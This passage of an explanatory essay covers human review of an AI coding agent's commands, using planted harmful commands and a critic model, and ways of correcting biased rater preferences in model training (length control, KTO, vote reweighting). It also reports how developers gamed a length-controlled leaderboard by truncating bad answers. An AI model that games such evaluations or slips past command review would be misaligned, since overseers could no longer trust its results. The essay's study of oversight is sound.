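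5. **About one request in six is a planted harmful command.** The software blocks it whatever he decides and tells him immediately whether he caught it. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who received pay and feedback were much better at telling good advice from bad. Feedback from real requests alone could make him complacent, because it would nearly always tell him that approving was fine.

6. **A critic examines the finished work.** It comes from a different developer, to make shared mistakes less likely, and has to point to a line of code or a failing test for each problem it reports. The programmer can then check its claims quickly and reject false alarms.

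If the agent issues 1,000 commands and the programmer spends a minute on each of the 128 requests in the earlier calculation, approvals take him a little over two hours. Spending ten seconds on every command would take nearly three hours. Batch review and reading the critic's reports add to the two hours, and someone also has to write convincing planted commands and keep the automated check up to date.

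Some evidence supports each step, but the steps could interfere with each other, as the warnings and written replies apparently did. To test the whole procedure, an employer could randomly assign teams to use it, then audit a sample of the commands that ran and the harmless ones that programmers refused. If the teams using it catch most of the planted commands but the audit finds as many real harmful commands as before, the programmers have probably learned to recognise the planted ones.

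## Can biased judgments be corrected after they are collected?

A better review procedure can't improve votes already cast, but developers may still be able to use them if they can estimate the direction and size of the raters' bias and adjust for it. Collecting more votes is easier, but it reduces only random error, not the bias that raters share.

### Why a larger crowd keeps its bias

If raters share a bias b and their independent random errors have variance σ², the expected squared error of the average of n ratings is

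b² + σ²/n

With a shared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the mean squared error of the average rating is 1.25 for one rater and 0.26 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.25, however many raters the developer hires.

Raters' random errors may not be independent either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters who work for the same company, under the same pressure and with the same distressing material. If they work in groups of 200 and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters, since 1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48. In the example above, their expected squared error would be 0.27, slightly higher than that of 100 independent raters.

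Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that strain leads raters to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. If a fifth of votes came from such raters, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer would get 53 percent of the vote in what would otherwise have been a tie. With β at 5, the earlier formula for training on preferences implies that a model that had given each kind of answer half the time would then give the comforting kind 65 percent of the time. Checking how often raters agree would not reveal the problem, because people with the same bias agree with each other. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the correlation among such raters or shown that strain shifts their votes.

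### Estimating the effect of length

The formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability of a vote is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of choices between pairs. To correct for a preference for long answers, a developer can add a term for length:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[(q_A − q_B) + w(l_A − l_B)])

Here q is an answer's quality, l is its length and w is how much length sways raters.

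Suppose A is better by 0.5, B is one unit longer and w is 0.8. The part in square brackets is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, so raters prefer B 57 percent of the time. A developer who leaves length out will conclude that B is better by 0.3, and more data will make the wrong ranking more certain. A's chance of winning by luck falls from about 7 percent with 100 votes to about one in a million with 1,000.

The developer can't work out w from this comparison alone, because the votes would look the same if B really were better by 0.3 and length had no effect. The developer needs other comparisons, with different gaps in length. Suppose A and B come from two models that also produce some pairs of equal length, and raters prefer the first model's answer in 62 percent of those pairs. The log odds are then ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5. They were −0.3 when the second model's answer was one unit longer, so w must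 be 0.8. In practice, software estimates w and all the quality scores together from thousands of votes. The developer then ranks the models by q alone to estimate how people would have voted if all the answers had been equally long.

*Does style matter?* (2024) applied this method to Chatbot Arena, LMSYS's website where visitors vote between answers from anonymous models. It corrected for length, headings, lists and bold text. Length had a weight of 0.249, about eight times the next largest. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard that also corrects for how long answers take to load.

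The weights depend on which features the developer includes. When LMSYS left out length, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists. Length could also reflect something useful, such as step-by-step reasoning that makes an answer both longer and better, in which case the correction would remove some real quality along with the bias. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomised trials, which could, for example, show raters the same content at different lengths.

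Developers can correct AI judges in the same way. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare other models' answers with those of a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that the baseline model's score ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 percent depending on whether it was told to be brief or detailed. After they estimated the effect of length and set it to zero, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 percent. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though this increase could be due to chance. Those rankings also came from human votes not yet corrected for length, so a closer match does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

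Developers can also exploit the correction itself. They could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters so that the formula attributes their poor results to length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this, the model's score rose from 3.7 to 25.9 percent. Limiting how much of a result the formula could attribute to length reduced the score to 12.2 percent, still more than three times its original score.

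### Is it a bias or a preference?

Even a perfect estimate of w can't show that preferring long answers is a mistake, because raters may still like detail after careful thought. A developer who removes the effect of length assumes that length was not part of what raters wanted.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot reveal both a person's goals and her biases. They divide a person into a goal, R, and a planner, p, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For every goal, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour.

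Suppose a rater always picks the longer answer. She may want correct answers and mistake length for correctness. She may want long answers and choose perfectly. Or she may want short answers and always choose the one she likes least. Her votes would be the same in all three cases, so collecting more of them cannot show which explanation is right.

The last explanation sounds absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule it out by preferring simple explanations. If we reverse both the goal and the planner, the two changes cancel out. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to state, so we can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. One of the simplest explanations is that the person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible explanation is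 more complicated, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation.

Developers therefore need an assumption about what people want or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. For many ratings, they need only assume that raters who are asked for the correct answer are trying to choose it. Questions with known answers can then reveal the raters' biases. Tversky and Kahneman made a similar assumption when they treated Bayes' rule as the standard for judging probabilities.

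The assumption is harder to make when there is no correct answer, such as when a rater decides which of two replies to a grieving user is kinder. Developers could ask her which of her choices were mistakes, but her opinion may be unstable too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

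Experiments can reveal some biases that observation can't. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model someone who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. If she misperceives a fixed share of the outcomes, her choices look exactly like those of an unbiased person facing different payoffs. But if she has confirmation bias, and tends to see a failure as a success when she expected success, an experimenter can detect it by making her favourite option fail repeatedly. She will keep choosing it, whereas an unbiased person will give up on it. In simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two apart fairly reliably. Biechy and colleagues think even 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users, and they did not test the method on people.

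### What if the model of human error is wrong?

No developer will estimate a bias exactly. In the length example, the estimated lead of A over B is w − 0.3. A developer who thinks w is 0.6 instead of 0.8 will underestimate A's lead but still rank A first. They would wrongly rank B first only if their estimate of w were below 0.3.

Small mistakes are not always so harmless. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied methods that infer a person's goal by watching what she does. They proved that a tiny error in the assumed model of her behaviour can lead to a badly wrong conclusion about her goal. But the proof uses a bias tailored to the exact actions in the data, which is unlikely to arise in practice. Under a milder condition, the expected squared error in the inferred goal is at most

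(2/c) × D

where D is the average gap between her assumed and actual behaviour, and c measures how sharply her behaviour distinguishes one goal from another. Improving the model of her biases then lowers the limit on the error.

The condition roughly means that wanting something more never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found exceptions, but many natural biases satisfied the condition in their simulations. When real people played a game of landing a spacecraft, small errors in the model also caused only small errors in the inferred goal.

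Treating every mistake as random can lead to large errors, though. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that methods that did this inferred people's goals much less accurately than methods given the type of bias. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. A method that assumes she saw both will infer that she doesn't much want the larger one. Developers make the same mistake if they take a rater's vote for an answer as evidence that she doesn't mind an error in it, when she couldn't have recognised the error.

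### Does building in loss aversion correct for it?

One training method takes its name from Kahneman and Tversky. Besides describing how people weigh probabilities, prospect theory holds that they judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to some reference point, and that losses count for more. Psychologists call this loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the value people put on gaining or losing an amount z as

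v = z^0.88 for a gain, and v = −2.25 × z^0.88 for a loss

A gain of $100 therefore has a value of about 58, and a loss of $100 a value of about −129.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, used this idea to design Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on answers that people have labelled good or bad. For each answer, the method calculates r, the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce that answer than it was before training. It compares r with a reference point, z₀, which is roughly the average of r across the model's outputs. Training then tries to increase

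1 / (1 + e^−k(r − z₀)) for good answers, and 1 / (1 + e^−k(z₀ − r)) for bad ones

where k sets how quickly the curve flattens. Like Tversky and Kahneman's function, this S-shaped curve responds less and less to changes far from the reference point, but it is easier to compute with.

On models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that learns from pairs of answers. In one comparison, a model trained with the method solved 53.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0 percent for Direct Preference Optimization. In another, the method still did better after Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90 percent of the good answers. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut one model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1 percent. *MR-Align* (2025) later built on the method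 to make reasoning models more factual.

But this success is not evidence that raters are loss-averse about text. By default, the method gives good and bad answers equal weight, which leaves loss aversion out. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, though they suggest giving the bad answers more weight for tasks such as avoiding toxic text. The curve's benefit may have little to do with psychology. The curve is flat at both ends, so answers with extreme values of r, some of which are probably mislabeled, have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues also think that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

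The method also does not correct the labels. When raters disagree, its default version makes the model more likely to give the answer that most of them prefer. In the length example, that is B, the worse answer. The method can therefore handle random variation between raters, but it will reproduce a bias they share.

To correct for loss aversion, a developer would have to estimate how much more weight raters give a flaw than an equally large merit, and then reduce the penalty for flaws. This correction would be right only if the raters were making a mistake. Someone rating medical advice may have good reason to give a dangerous error more weight than a helpful detail.

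### Giving some judgments less weight

Developers could also keep the votes as they are but count some of them less. Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time, two others are right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is right 79 percent of the time. The best rule weights each vote by

ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is that rater's chance of being right. The weights are 2.2 for the first rater and 0.4 for each of the others, so the first rater always decides and accuracy rises to 90 percent. But if she only claims to be right 90 percent of the time, and is really no better than the others, the same weights reduce accuracy from 65 to 60 percent.

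Developers therefore need to know how well raters are calibrated, meaning how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. They can measure this with test questions. AISI's agenda lists as open questions whether developers could improve training by giving less weight to a rater's less confident choices or to badly calibrated raters, and whether pooling several raters' confidence-weighted answers would help.

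Confidence is most misleading when whatever causes the error also makes people more confident, as long explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Suppose 57 of 100 raters prefer the longer of two answers, and weighting by confidence makes each of their votes count one and a half times as much as the others. The longer answer's share of the vote then rises from 57 to 67 percent, which makes the bias worse. Test questions would reveal the problem only if they included long answers that are wrong.

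People can also grow more confident without learning anything. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, a chooser with confirmation bias sometimes settled on a worse option and became more and more sure of it, because she mistook its failures for successes. After 1,000 choices, the biased chooser had lost 17 times as much as an unbiased one.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, had an AI judge estimate how likely each vote was to reflect a cognitive bias, and gave less weight to votes that seemed more likely to be biased. They tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 known biases, using simulated votes with three biased choices for every sound one. With that ratio, sound votes outweigh biased ones only if each biased vote counts for less than a third as much as a sound one. A model trained on the reweighted votes chose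 the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent when all votes counted equally and 42.4 percent before any training on the votes.

The improvement depended on whether the judge could detect the bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85 percent accuracy, the model improved by over 80 percentage points compared with equal weighting. For the four where the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the model improved by at most one point. This makes the method least useful for biases that nobody has taught the judge to detect. When the judge can already identify the biased answer, a developer could train directly on its judgments. Horter and colleagues compared their method only with fixed and random weights, so their results don't show whether the votes added anything to those judgments.
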